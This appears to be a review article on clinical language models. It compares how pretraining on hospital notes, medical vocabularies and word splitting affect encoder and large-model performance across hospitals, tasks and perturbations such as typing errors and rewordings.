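In *ClinicalBERT*, Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath (2020) measured how much a model gains from training on a hospital's own notes. Their ClinicalBERT is separate from the models that Alsentzer and colleagues released, but it too continues BERT's training on MIMIC-III. It correctly predicted 85.7% of the hidden tokens in unseen notes from the same Boston hospital, compared with 49.5% for plain BERT. Both models used BERT's vocabulary, so the whole gain came from the training text.

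The gain on a practical task was much smaller. Huang and colleagues used discharge summaries to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They scored the predictions by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. ClinicalBERT scored 0.714 and BERT 0.692, and each score varied by about 0.02 between runs.

### Using a finished model elsewhere

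In 2021, Bear Don't Walk, Sun and colleagues wrote that it was not well understood whether pretrained models generalise across hospitals and clinical settings. The answer depends partly on whether a hospital uses a model that others have already fine-tuned, without changing it, or fine-tunes a pretrained encoder on its own labelled notes.

Results vary widely when models are used unchanged at a new hospital. *Generalizable clinical note section identification with large language models* reports that earlier models for finding note sections reached an F1 of up to 90 at the hospital that supplied the labels, but as low as 60 at another. The Bern study's large language model, which has 24 billion parameters and was fine-tuned to identify patients' other illnesses, had an F1 of 92 on Bern records and, without further training, 88 on 250 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV.

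*Automating surgical procedure extraction for society of surgeons adult cardiac surgery registry* found no significant drop in performance when an encoder trained at a health system's main hospital processed notes from its other hospitals, even though some surgeons worked only at those hospitals and the mix of operations was different. But notes from hospitals in one system may be more alike than notes from unrelated hospitals. The task probably matters too, since section headings depend more on local templates than the names of heart operations do.

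Differences in labelling can also lower scores. *Clinical document corpora* describes experiments with two collections of German notes on cancer and kidney disease. The results varied enormously, and much of the variation seemed to depend on how the researchers matched the collections' categories. If one hospital's annotators label "chest pain" as a symptom and another's label it as a problem, a model can find every mention and still score badly.

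### CLIFT: large drops with several possible causes

Pal (2023) reports the largest losses in *CLIFT*, a test of question answering on clinical notes. Pal fine-tuned 12 encoders on emrQA, a collection of almost 400,000 questions and answers that a program generated from templates. Each model receives a note and a question and marks the words in the note that answer the question. Pal then tested the models on 7,500 new questions in five sets, on heart disease, medication, obesity, smoking and cancer.

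Every model's F1 fell by 44 to 73 points on every new question set. PubMedBERT had the best score on emrQA but dropped by 70 points on heart disease. A version of RoBERTa, an encoder with a general vocabulary, had the best scores on medication (25.0), heart disease (29.9) and obesity (19.9). It had already been trained to answer questions about general text. The best models on cancer and smoking also had general vocabularies. PubMedBERT's medical vocabulary therefore gave it no evident protection against these drops.

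Unfamiliar hospital text is also a poor explanation for the drop. All five sets of new notes came from MIMIC-III, and two of the encoders, Clinical BERT and a version of BlueBERT, lost at least 44 points despite having already trained on MIMIC-III notes. Because the sets share one source, CLIFT also can't show how scores would vary between new hospitals.

Pal divides the change in error between an old and a new test set into three parts:

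error(old test) − error(new test) = [error(old test) − error(old population)] + [error(old population) − error(new population)] + [error(new population) − error(new test)]

A "population" is all the text of one kind, and each test set is a sample from it. The first bracketed term grows when researchers tune a model to the old test set. The last term reflects chance in which examples the new test set contains. Only the middle term measures a real difference between the two kinds of text.

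The published losses are totals, and even the middle term combines several changes. With at least 1,000 questions in each new set, chance is unlikely to explain much of a 44-point drop. But Pal converted the new notes to lower case, removed their punctuation and wrote out some abbreviations. The new sets also have some question templates that emrQA lacks. Any of these changes could lower scores even at the same hospital, so the result is better evidence that question answering is fragile than a measurement of the effect of moving a model to a new hospital.

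### Eye clinics in Baltimore

Harrigian and colleagues separated training text from vocabulary more cleanly. They used records from 692,486 eye-related visits to the Johns Hopkins hospital system in Baltimore. A program searched the notes for mentions of 19 conditions and treatments related to diabetic eye disease. Two eye specialists checked the mentions from 736 visits and labelled details such as which eye a condition affected, how severe it was and whether it was current.

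The models had to infer these details in 14 tasks. The score is macro F1, which averages the F1 of each label so that rare labels count as much as common ones. Always choosing the most common label for the condition and wording scored 62.

Harrigian and colleagues first fine-tuned BERT and Clinical BERT, which have the same vocabulary. They then pretrained these models further on about 192 million tokens of eye notes from patients outside the labelled set and repeated the fine-tuning. Finally, they pretrained two encoders from random weights on those notes, one with BERT's vocabulary and one with a vocabulary built from the notes.

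| Starting weights | Vocabulary | Pretraining on local eye notes | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | BERT's | no | 75 |
| Clinical BERT | BERT's | no | 74 |
| BERT | BERT's | yes | 82 |
| Clinical BERT | BERT's | yes | 82 |
| Random | BERT's | yes | 77 |
| Random | local | yes | 81 |

Clinical BERT did not benefit from its earlier training on intensive-care notes. Training on local notes raised scores by 7 or 8 points without changing the vocabulary. BERT's score for identifying the affected eye rose from 84 to 92. This is strong evidence that narrow training text was limiting both models.

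The local vocabulary also helped, adding 4 points among the encoders that started from random weights. However, the 95% confidence intervals overlap (73 to 81 and 78 to 84), and the team could do only one pretraining run for each vocabulary. The gain appeared only with full fine-tuning. When the researchers froze the encoder's weights and trained just the output layer, the encoders scored 71 with either vocabulary.

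These runs cover three of the four encoders needed for a full comparison. The missing one combines a local vocabulary with general pretraining. With the general vocabulary, starting from BERT's weights raised the score from 77 to 82, slightly above the 81 for the local vocabulary without general pretraining. The general vocabulary was therefore a handicap only for the model trained from scratch on the eye notes. A hospital that starts from an existing encoder may lose little by keeping that encoder's vocabulary.

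The hospital and the specialty changed together in this experiment, so it can't show which mattered more. Other studies suggest that the kind of document has a large effect. *Information extraction from German radiological reports* describes models trained first on reports of head CT scans and then fine-tuned on new kinds of report. With the same amount of fine-tuning data, the better model reached 86% on reports of head MRI scans but only 74% on reports of whole-body examinations. Head CT and head MRI reports have a similar mix of findings.

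*Fine-Tuning Bidirectional Encoder Representations From Transformers (BERT)–Based Models* reports a similar pattern for matching medical names to standard entries. The source of an encoder's training text made little difference if it resembled the text of the task, but a large difference if it didn't. Eye-clinic notes are very different from intensive care notes, which may be why local training helped so much in Baltimore.

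### San Francisco's notes and vocabulary

A hospital with enough notes can train an encoder from scratch. Sushil, Ludwig and colleagues (2022) trained one at the University of California, San Francisco, and described it in *Developing a general-purpose clinical language inference model from a large corpus*. They used 75 million notes on 2.25 million patients, which contained 39 billion words, almost 80 times as many as MIMIC-III. The notes came from many departments and included telephone records, pathology reports and discharge summaries.

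The team built a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens from these notes, about twice the size of BERT's. It includes "neoplasm", "anticoagulants" and "appendectomy", which BERT's vocabulary lacks, and leaves out BERT's entries for "Communists" and "Cyrillic". It has more procedure names, such as "Parathyroidectomy", and fewer protein and chemical names than a vocabulary from PubMed.

Sushil and colleagues compared the resulting model, UCSF-BERT, with others on public tests and on two tasks that used San Francisco discharge summaries. The tasks were to assign the 50 most frequent diagnosis codes and to infer which classes of drug a patient had received.

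| Model | Clinical concepts (F1) | MedNLI (accuracy, %) | Diagnosis codes, San Francisco (F1) | Drug classes, San Francisco (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical BERT | 86.3 | 81.8 | 51.0 | 74.0 |
| BioBERT | 86.0 | 82.5 | 52.0 | 74.3 |
| SciBERT | 86.3 | 79.7 | 53.7 | 74.8 |
| BioLM | 88.1 | 87.1 | 54.4 | 76.0 |
| UCSF-BERT | 88.3 | 86.8 | 56.2 | 77.3 |
| GatorTron-OG | 89.1 | 88.6 | 56.7 | 77.4 |

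On the public tests, UCSF-BERT performed about as well as BioLM, an encoder of similar size with a PubMed vocabulary, even though only BioLM had trained on MIMIC-III, the source of MedNLI. Training on a large and varied collection of notes from one hospital can evidently prepare an encoder for another hospital's text, provided the encoder is then fine-tuned on labelled examples from the other hospital.

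UCSF-BERT beat every model of similar size on UCSF's own tasks. Its vocabulary could have helped by fitting more of each document into the model. It encodes the test sets in nearly 20% fewer tokens than BERT's vocabulary does, so the 512-token limit allows about a quarter more text. The discharge summaries have a median length of at least 1,000 tokens, so every model with this limit still misses much of a typical summary.

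The amount of text a model receives clearly affects its score on diagnosis codes. A version of UCSF-BERT limited to 128 tokens scored 39.1, 17 points below the standard version. The two versions scored almost the same on clinical concepts, where the test sentences are short. If each doubling of the text added an equal number of points, a quarter more text would add a little under 3 points, about half of UCSF-BERT's 5.2-point lead over Clinical BERT.

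SciBERT's scores also suggest a benefit from shorter inputs. SciBERT has a scientific vocabulary and was not trained on hospital notes, yet it beat Clinical BERT by 2.7 points on diagnosis codes. It scored 2.1 points lower than Clinical BERT on MedNLI, which uses short sentences.

The comparison with BioLM suggests that UCSF-BERT's lead came mainly from its training text, not its vocabulary. UCSF-BERT's vocabulary shortened inputs by only about 5% compared with BioLM's PubMed vocabulary, too little to explain much of a lead of 1.8 points on diagnosis codes and 1.3 on drug classes. UCSF-BERT was trained on notes from the hospital that wrote the summaries, possibly including some of the test summaries without their labels. Sushil and colleagues concluded that relevant training text appears to matter more than diverse but less relevant text. Because they changed the vocabulary and the text together,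 the experiment can't show exactly how much each contributed.

GatorTron-OG scored slightly higher than UCSF-BERT on both San Francisco tasks, even though its clinical training text came from Florida and MIMIC-III rather than San Francisco. GatorTron-OG has 345 million parameters, compared with 135 million for UCSF-BERT, so training on local notes may matter less for a larger model.

UCSF-BERT still had trouble with abbreviations in the public test of clinical concepts, despite its large training collection and clinical vocabulary. One example was "NGTD", which means that a culture has shown no growth to date. Sushil and colleagues expected such terms to need particular attention when a model moves between institutions.

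### The encoders of 2025

Two clinical encoders from 2025 build on ModernBERT, a general encoder that accepts up to 8,192 tokens at a time. For *Clinical ModernBERT*, Lee, Wu and Chiang (2025) added some clinical tokens to ModernBERT's tokeniser. They trained the model on 40 million PubMed abstracts, descriptions of medical codes, and discharge summaries and radiology reports from MIMIC-IV. All the hospital notes therefore came from Boston. In their ablations, they tested different ways of masking tokens during training but did not test the model without the added tokens, so the value of those tokens is unknown.

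Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025) kept ModernBERT's general vocabulary of 50,368 tokens in *BioClinical ModernBERT*. To reduce reliance on a single hospital, they collected 20 clinical datasets from several countries, alongside 50.7 billion tokens of biomedical literature. But MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV still supplied over 95% of the clinical text, and chest X-ray reports from CheXpert Plus made up most of the rest. The other 17 datasets contain only about 10 million tokens in total, and some are exam questions or simulated consultations.

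Sounack and colleagues fine-tuned their model and several others on five tasks. The table shows F1 scores on three of those tasks for the smaller version of each encoder.

| Encoder | Longest input (tokens) | Patients' conditions, Boston | Chest X-ray findings, Seattle | Identifying details, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical BERT | 512 | 25.8 | 95.0 | 74.2 |
| Clinical-Longformer | 4,096 | 46.4 | 95.2 | 82.3 |
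| ModernBERT | 8,192 | 48.4 | 94.0 | 78.3 |
| Clinical ModernBERT | 8,192 | 54.9 | 93.7 | 44.4 |
| BioClinical ModernBERT | 8,192 | 58.1 | 95.1 | 82.7 |

ModernBERT scored almost twice as high as Clinical BERT at identifying patients' conditions from long notes, even though Clinical BERT had trained on notes from the same database and ModernBERT had no special clinical training. Further medical training raised ModernBERT's score by about 10 points with its vocabulary unchanged, but the same training raised the larger version's score by only 2.5 points.

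The longer input limit also weakens one of the main arguments for a medical vocabulary. Even at 2.7 tokens per word, 8,192 tokens hold about 3,000 words, which is enough for many complete notes. Encoding a note in fewer tokens still saves computation, but it is no longer necessary for fitting an ordinary note into the model's input.

On the Seattle reports, all the encoders scored within 1.5 points of each other after fine-tuning on labelled sentences from the same hospital. The task was easy and the inputs were short, but the result suggests that labelled data from the hospital where a model will be used can make the choice of encoder unimportant.

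The results for finding identifying details are harder to interpret. Sounack and colleagues credit their model's score partly to datasets that contain realistic invented names, whereas MIMIC has markers in their place. Clinical ModernBERT, whose notes all came from MIMIC-IV, scored 44.4, which seems to support this explanation. But Lee and colleagues report F1 scores of 96.5 and 96.6 for Clinical ModernBERT on two other tests of this task, slightly above ModernBERT's 95.7 and 94.8. Sounack and colleagues also found that the published Clinical ModernBERT has the settings of an older BERT design, so a technical fault may explain its low score. Clinical BERT and BioBERT scored almost the same, 74.2 and 74.3, although only Clinical BERT had trained on notes with markers.

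These scores don't settle the question of vocabulary, because none of the encoders that Sounack and colleagues compared has a vocabulary built mainly from medical text, as PubMedBERT does. The tests show that the new encoders adapt well to several collections. But neither paper fine-tunes a model on one hospital's labelled notes and tests it on another's, so the results don't show how well a fine-tuned model would perform in a new hospital.

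### Retraining on local notes

Huang and colleagues recommended that hospitals train ClinicalBERT on their own records rather than rely on the public version, because notes vary by institution and setting. This continued pretraining needs no labels, so a hospital mainly needs access to the notes and a secure computer that can process them.

The Baltimore experiment supports their advice and suggests that a hospital may not need a huge collection. Pretraining on only 16,384 samples gave about the same scores as using the full set of eye notes. With 1,024 samples, only one of the four set-ups, Clinical BERT with full fine-tuning, showed a significant gain.

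Local pretraining does not always help this much. *Identifying Risk Factors Associated With Lower Back Pain* continued training BlueBERT, already pretrained on MIMIC-III, on 57,000 relevant notes. Performance rose by about 2%, which was not statistically significant. A hospital can find out whether the extra training is worthwhile by labelling a small set of its own notes and testing the model before and after. It needs such a test set anyway, since MIMIC scores don't measure how well a model handles local abbreviations and templates.

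## Whether word splitting still matters in large language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from encoders like BERT. Large language models, which generate text, differ from them in ways that should make word splitting less harmful. Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, five times the size of BERT's, and was trained on 18 trillion tokens of text, compared with BERT's 3.3 billion words. When Zhu and colleagues tested it on hospital records, they gave it up to 8,192 tokens at once, 16 times BERT's limit.

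The amount of training text may matter most. A drug name that occurs once in every 10 million words would appear about 330 times in BERT's training text and more than a million times in Qwen 2.5's, usually split into the same pieces each time. The larger model would therefore have far more examples from which to learn to combine the pieces. The experiments on Llama 2 suggest that such models rebuild many split words in their early layers.

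### Current tokenisers still split medical words

Larger vocabularies have not ended the splitting. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a standard tokeniser cuts "Spirometry", a test of lung function, into Spi-rom-etry. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) shows that Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model with a much smaller vocabulary than Qwen's, splits "bacteria" into B-acter-ia and "antibiotics" into ant-ib-iot-ics.

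A larger vocabulary doesn't always split text into fewer tokens. Qwen's vocabulary is larger than Llama 3's, but the intensive-care records that Zhu and colleagues used average 13,456 tokens with Qwen's tokeniser and 12,145 with Llama 3's.

Zhu and colleagues shortened these records by adding medical tokens, but much of the saving seems to come from joining routine phrases rather than from keeping drug and disease names whole. The most frequent additions for both models include "Heart rate", "Infusion", "pressure by" and "mmH", the start of the blood-pressure unit mmHg. Such phrases recur constantly because the records are lists of measurements and events turned into text.

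### Small clinical models against GPT-3 in 2023

*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) compared 12 models on three tasks that use hospital text. The table shows scores on MedNLI and on RadQA, a set of questions about radiology reports.

| Model | Parameters | Main training text | MedNLI accuracy (%) | RadQA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 220 million | general | 81.8 | 66.2 |
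| Clinical-T5-Base | 220 million | hospital notes | 85.5 | 71.0 |
| RoBERTa | 345 million | general | 85.2 | 68.4 |
| GatorTron | 345 million | hospital notes | 88.3 | 75.9 |
| T5-XL | 3 billion | general | 86.9 | 72.9 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | general | 80.5 | 61.9 |

GPT-3 was by far the largest model and had the lowest scores in this selection, but the researchers only prompted it, whereas they fine-tuned the smaller models on labelled examples. When they cut the RadQA training data to 49 question-answer pairs, GPT-3 beat the fine-tuned clinical models.

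As in the PubMedBERT ablation, the vocabulary and the starting weights changed together. Clinical-T5-Base, which had a clinical vocabulary and random starting weights, scored 3% higher on RadQA and 5% higher on the third task than a version that continued training from T5-Base's weights. The paper suggests that a badly chosen learning rate may have lowered that version's scores.

The paper does give a useful estimate of what a general vocabulary costs. On the notes in MIMIC, T5's general tokeniser produced about 1.12 tokens for each token from a clinical tokeniser of the same size. The computation needed to process text is roughly:

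cost = 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A general vocabulary therefore adds about 12% to the cost of running a given model. T5-XL costs several times as much to run as a clinical model with similar scores, because it has many more parameters.

Results from 2023 were already mixed. *A Survey of Spanish Clinical Language Models* found that no Spanish clinical model, even one adapted from the best open general model, could beat a large general multilingual model or a closed commercial one.

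### Do models make more mistakes when words are split?

Pawar and colleagues looked for a direct link between splitting and errors. They tested four open models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, on seven tasks and calculated a penalty for the split words in each input. If splitting causes errors, the inputs a model gets wrong should have higher penalties on average than the ones it gets right.

Their most successful measure was the contextual penalty. For a word split into k tokens, it is:

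penalty = (weight ÷ k) × [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₖ)]

Each p is the probability the model gives that token, based on the text before it. The weight is 2 for common nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which carry most of a sentence's meaning, and 1 for other words. A word that is not split has no penalty.

If a model gives the four pieces of "antibiotics" probabilities of 0.1, 0.9, 1 and 1, the penalty is (2 ÷ 4) × (0.9 + 0.1), or 0.5. The first piece is easier to predict if the sentence has already mentioned bacteria. If that piece's probability rises to 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.3.

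The researchers tried several ways of combining the penalties of all the words in an input. Taking the highest penalty, or the average of the three highest, worked best. With either method, wrong answers had significantly higher penalties in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Chance alone would produce one or two such results at the 5% level they used.

This is good evidence of a link, but splitting may not be the cause. Some of the link may exist because longer inputs are harder. The total number of tokens in the input, which mostly measures length, was significant in 12 of the 28 combinations. On school mathematics problems, it was significant for all four models, while the contextual penalty was significant for at most one.

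Rarity is another possible explanation, as it was for the heavily split Spanish names. In one task, the models had to name the country a place is in. None of the four models placed the Raysko Praskalo waterfall in Bulgaria, and all four tokenisers split its name. But a model is also less likely to have learned facts about a place that its training text seldom mentions. All four models placed Helsinki in Finland, although two of the tokenisers split "Helsinki". A rare disease has the same two disadvantages as the waterfall, so a penalty of this kind doesn't show how much is due to splitting and how much to rarity.

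Pawar and colleagues call bad splitting a weak cause among many, note that models also make errors when no word is split, and claim only a correlation. None of their seven datasets is medical. The tasks range from finding names in news reports to writing Python code.

The results suggest that larger vocabularies help. When the penalty was measured as the average of the three highest, the link was significant on six of the seven tasks for Phi-3.5 and five for Mistral, which have small vocabularies. It was significant on four for Qwen 2.5 and two for Llama 3, which have larger ones. Four models are too few to be sure, and they differ in many ways besides vocabulary size.

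### "Clinical tokens" in Llama 2

A more direct test is to add medical tokens to a large model's vocabulary and see whether the model improves. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) did this for Chinese in *Medical knowledge representation enhancement in large language models through clinical tokens optimization*, using the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They built a vocabulary of 12,000 tokens from Chinese medical text and merged it with Llama 2's own. The medical entries, which they called "clinical tokens", include the Chinese terms for diabetes and for a routine blood test.

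Adding Chinese and medical tokens to Llama 2's vocabulary cut the average from 1.52 tokens per Chinese character to 0.74. An input of 4,096 tokens could then hold about 5,500 characters instead of 2,700, and fine-tuning took under five hours instead of more than nine. English notes would gain much less. Llama 2's original vocabulary has few Chinese characters, so much of the improvement comes from adding Chinese rather than medical terms.

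The researchers trained the enlarged model further on Chinese medical text and then fine-tuned it to answer patients' questions. They compared it with the original Llama 2 and with Chinese-LLaMA2, a version with general Chinese tokens. They scored the answers with BERTScore, which measures how close an answer's words are in meaning to those of a reference answer, with 1 for a perfect match. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, also rated the answers from 1 to 10.

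| Model | BERTScore | Overall rating | Rating for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.715 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| Chinese-LLaMA2 | 0.713 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Llama 2 with clinical tokens | 0.732 | 7.5 | 7.0 |

The model with clinical tokens did best on every measure, but the experiment can't show that the tokens were responsible. Chinese-LLaMA2 received the same fine-tuning, but not the further training on medical text that preceded it. A fair comparison would give both models that training.

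A smaller comparison in the same study comes closer to isolating the effect of vocabulary. The researchers also built medical vocabularies of 22,000 and 32,000 tokens and repeated the training with each. BERTScore was 0.732 with 12,000 tokens, 0.726 with 22,000 and 0.727 with 32,000, so more medical tokens did not help. They attribute this to long tokens, which can hide connections between words. The Chinese word for "treadmill" begins with the word for "running", but a model that receives each as a single token has to learn the connection separately.

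### Medical tokens in models of up to 32 billion parameters

Zhu and colleagues tested larger models as well as the small ones whose scores rose with new tokens. The task was again to identify which of 25 conditions an intensive-care patient had.

| Model | F1, original tokens | F1, medical tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 18.9 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 17.3 | 16.4 |
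| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 17.7 | 17.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 20.5 | 19.1 |

All four models scored slightly lower with the medical tokens but ran much faster. The training was designed to make the new tokens imitate the original model's answers, so the models had little chance to score higher even if splitting was a serious handicap. The result supports the claim that medical tokens save computation with a small drop in scores more strongly than the claim that whole words have no value.

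The same paper shows that a specialised vocabulary fitted to one hospital's records can worsen predictions at another, at least in a small model. The researchers took tokens fitted to records from Boston and used them, without further training, on records from Stanford. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3, F1 for predicting readmission fell to 1.4, compared with 9.8 for the original tokens and 19.1 for tokens fitted to Stanford's own records. A small Qwen model lost only about a point.

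### Typing errors in questions about scans

In *Perceive and Calibrate*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, questions about medical scans. They inserted, deleted, swapped or replaced letters in the questions. The table shows accuracy on CT scan questions that had a fixed set of answers.

| Model | Original question (%) | With typing errors (%) | Loss (points) |
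|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 79.6 | 77.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 70.7 | 66.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 73.9 | 66.8 | 7.1 |
| Lingshu, 7 billion, medical | 78.6 | 69.3 | 9.3 |
| InternVL-3, 9 billion | 75.7 | 59.3 | 16.4 |

Typing errors still matter, but how much they matter varies widely between models. The percentages are consistent with a test of 280 questions. If that is the test's size, typing errors left GPT-5-Mini with seven fewer correct answers and InternVL-3 with 46 fewer. Medical training did not make Lingshu more resistant to typing errors than Qwen2.5-VL.

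Xu and colleagues did not test whether word splitting caused these losses, which would have required comparing models that differ only in their tokeniser. They found that the models could partly correct the errors when asked to, and used this ability to build a correction procedure in which several copies of a model revise the question before it is answered. The procedure requires no change to the vocabulary.

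Li, Zhan and colleagues (2024) report a much more alarming result in *CancerLLM*. They trained Mistral, a general model with 7 billion parameters, on 2.7 million notes and about 516,000 pathology reports from cancer patients in Minnesota. After fine-tuning, the model wrote exactly the right diagnosis for 83.5% of notes. When they misspelt 2% of the words in the fine-tuning examples, the figure fell to 0.09%.

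Misspellings alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop, and a fault in the experiment seems more likely. The harm did not grow with the number of errors, and the score was slightly higher, at 0.27%, when 8% of words were misspelt. Exact matching is also a harsh test for real notes. In one case the doctor had written "metastatic lung cnacer", and the model's correctly spelt answer counted as wrong. The researchers did not examine word splitting.

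### Cases retold in other words

Models can also be unstable when every word is spelt correctly. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares the treatment decisions of language models and clinicians when the patient's gender or the style of the text changes but the clinical facts do not. The models changed their recommendations more often than the clinicians did. Changing "he" to "she" hardly affects how a tokeniser splits a text, so splitting is a poor explanation for the gender part of the result.

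*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports a loss of about ten points when medical exam cases were retold in a patient's voice. It tested 12 open clinical models with up to 24 billion parameters, and the larger ones were no more stable. The loss remained after controlling for text length and for missing or added details.

Word splitting does not explain this result well either. Patients tend to use everyday words, which tokenisers usually keep whole, so a model whose errors came mainly from split medical terms should do better on the retold cases. The cause is still uncertain because the researchers did not compare the patients' versions with neutral rewordings produced in the same way.

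### Brand names and invented drugs

A lower score after swapping a drug's brand and generic names would not show that splitting caused the harm, even though drug names seem the best place to look for it. The swap changes how the tokeniser splits the name, but it also changes what the model has to know. A model may fail on a brand name simply because it never learned which drug the brand contains. This problem applies to RABBITS, a dataset that Gallifant and colleagues made in 2024 to test whether models treat the two names as equivalent. *Zero-Shot ATC Coding with Large Language Models for Clinical Assessments* (2024) describes a set of 3,680 product names from it, each paired with an expert-checked standard drug code.

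The real prescription notes in that paper combine several problems. One reads "microlax miroenema", a brand name followed by a misspelling of "microenema".

*What's in a Name?* (2026) finds that models rely on the parts of drug names, sometimes too much. The study compared invented names that had real drug endings with nonsense words. Models often treated the invented names as real drugs in the class suggested by the ending. Some took "tablecillin" for a plausible drug because "-cillin" is the ending of penicillin and related drugs. In multiple-choice questions, the effect was stronger in larger models.

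This complicates the argument for splitting words into meaningful pieces. Recognising "-cillin" can help a model make a sensible guess about an unfamiliar antibiotic, but it can also lead the model to describe a drug that doesn't exist. The experiment varied the names and not the tokeniser, so it doesn't show whether splitting them differently would reduce these mistakes.

### Edited cases and real notes

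General models that use word pieces can now diagnose difficult cases accurately. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and physicians 47%.

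*微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (Chinese news site 凤凰网, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI diagnostic system worked best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models. It also notes that the comparison left out the specialists who would normally handle such cases.

Given these scores, it is hard to argue that splitting medical terms into word pieces prevents a model from understanding them. Microsoft did not vary the vocabulary, so the scores don't show whether a medical vocabulary would improve the system further.

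These results also provide little evidence about raw hospital notes. Doctors and editors prepare a published case for readers who have never met the patient, so it has few misspellings and explains what matters. The emergency cases come from hospital records, but the system worked through them as simulated consultations and did not have to extract facts from hurried notes. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish an effect on patients' outcomes and a hospital study is planned.

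The 2023 comparison of clinical and general models had already found that a model with more medical knowledge can be worse at handling clinical notes. GatorTron, trained mainly on hospital notes, scored 10 points lower on the US medical licensing exam than PubMedGPT, a larger model trained on research literature. But GatorTron scored 6 points higher on RadQA, a set of questions about radiology reports.

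Zhu and colleagues tested medical tokens on real discharge summaries, which contained typing errors. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the tokens barely changed F1, which rose from 29.8 to 30.0 for predicting readmission and from 3.5 to 3.6 for assigning the main type of diagnosis. The smallest Llama 3 improved from 20.1 to 30.2 on readmission, but the share of its answers in the required format also rose, from 70% to 92%, which may explain much of the gain. Both models are very small by current standards. There seems to be no published experiment that changes the vocabulary of a leading model and tests it on unedited hospital notes.
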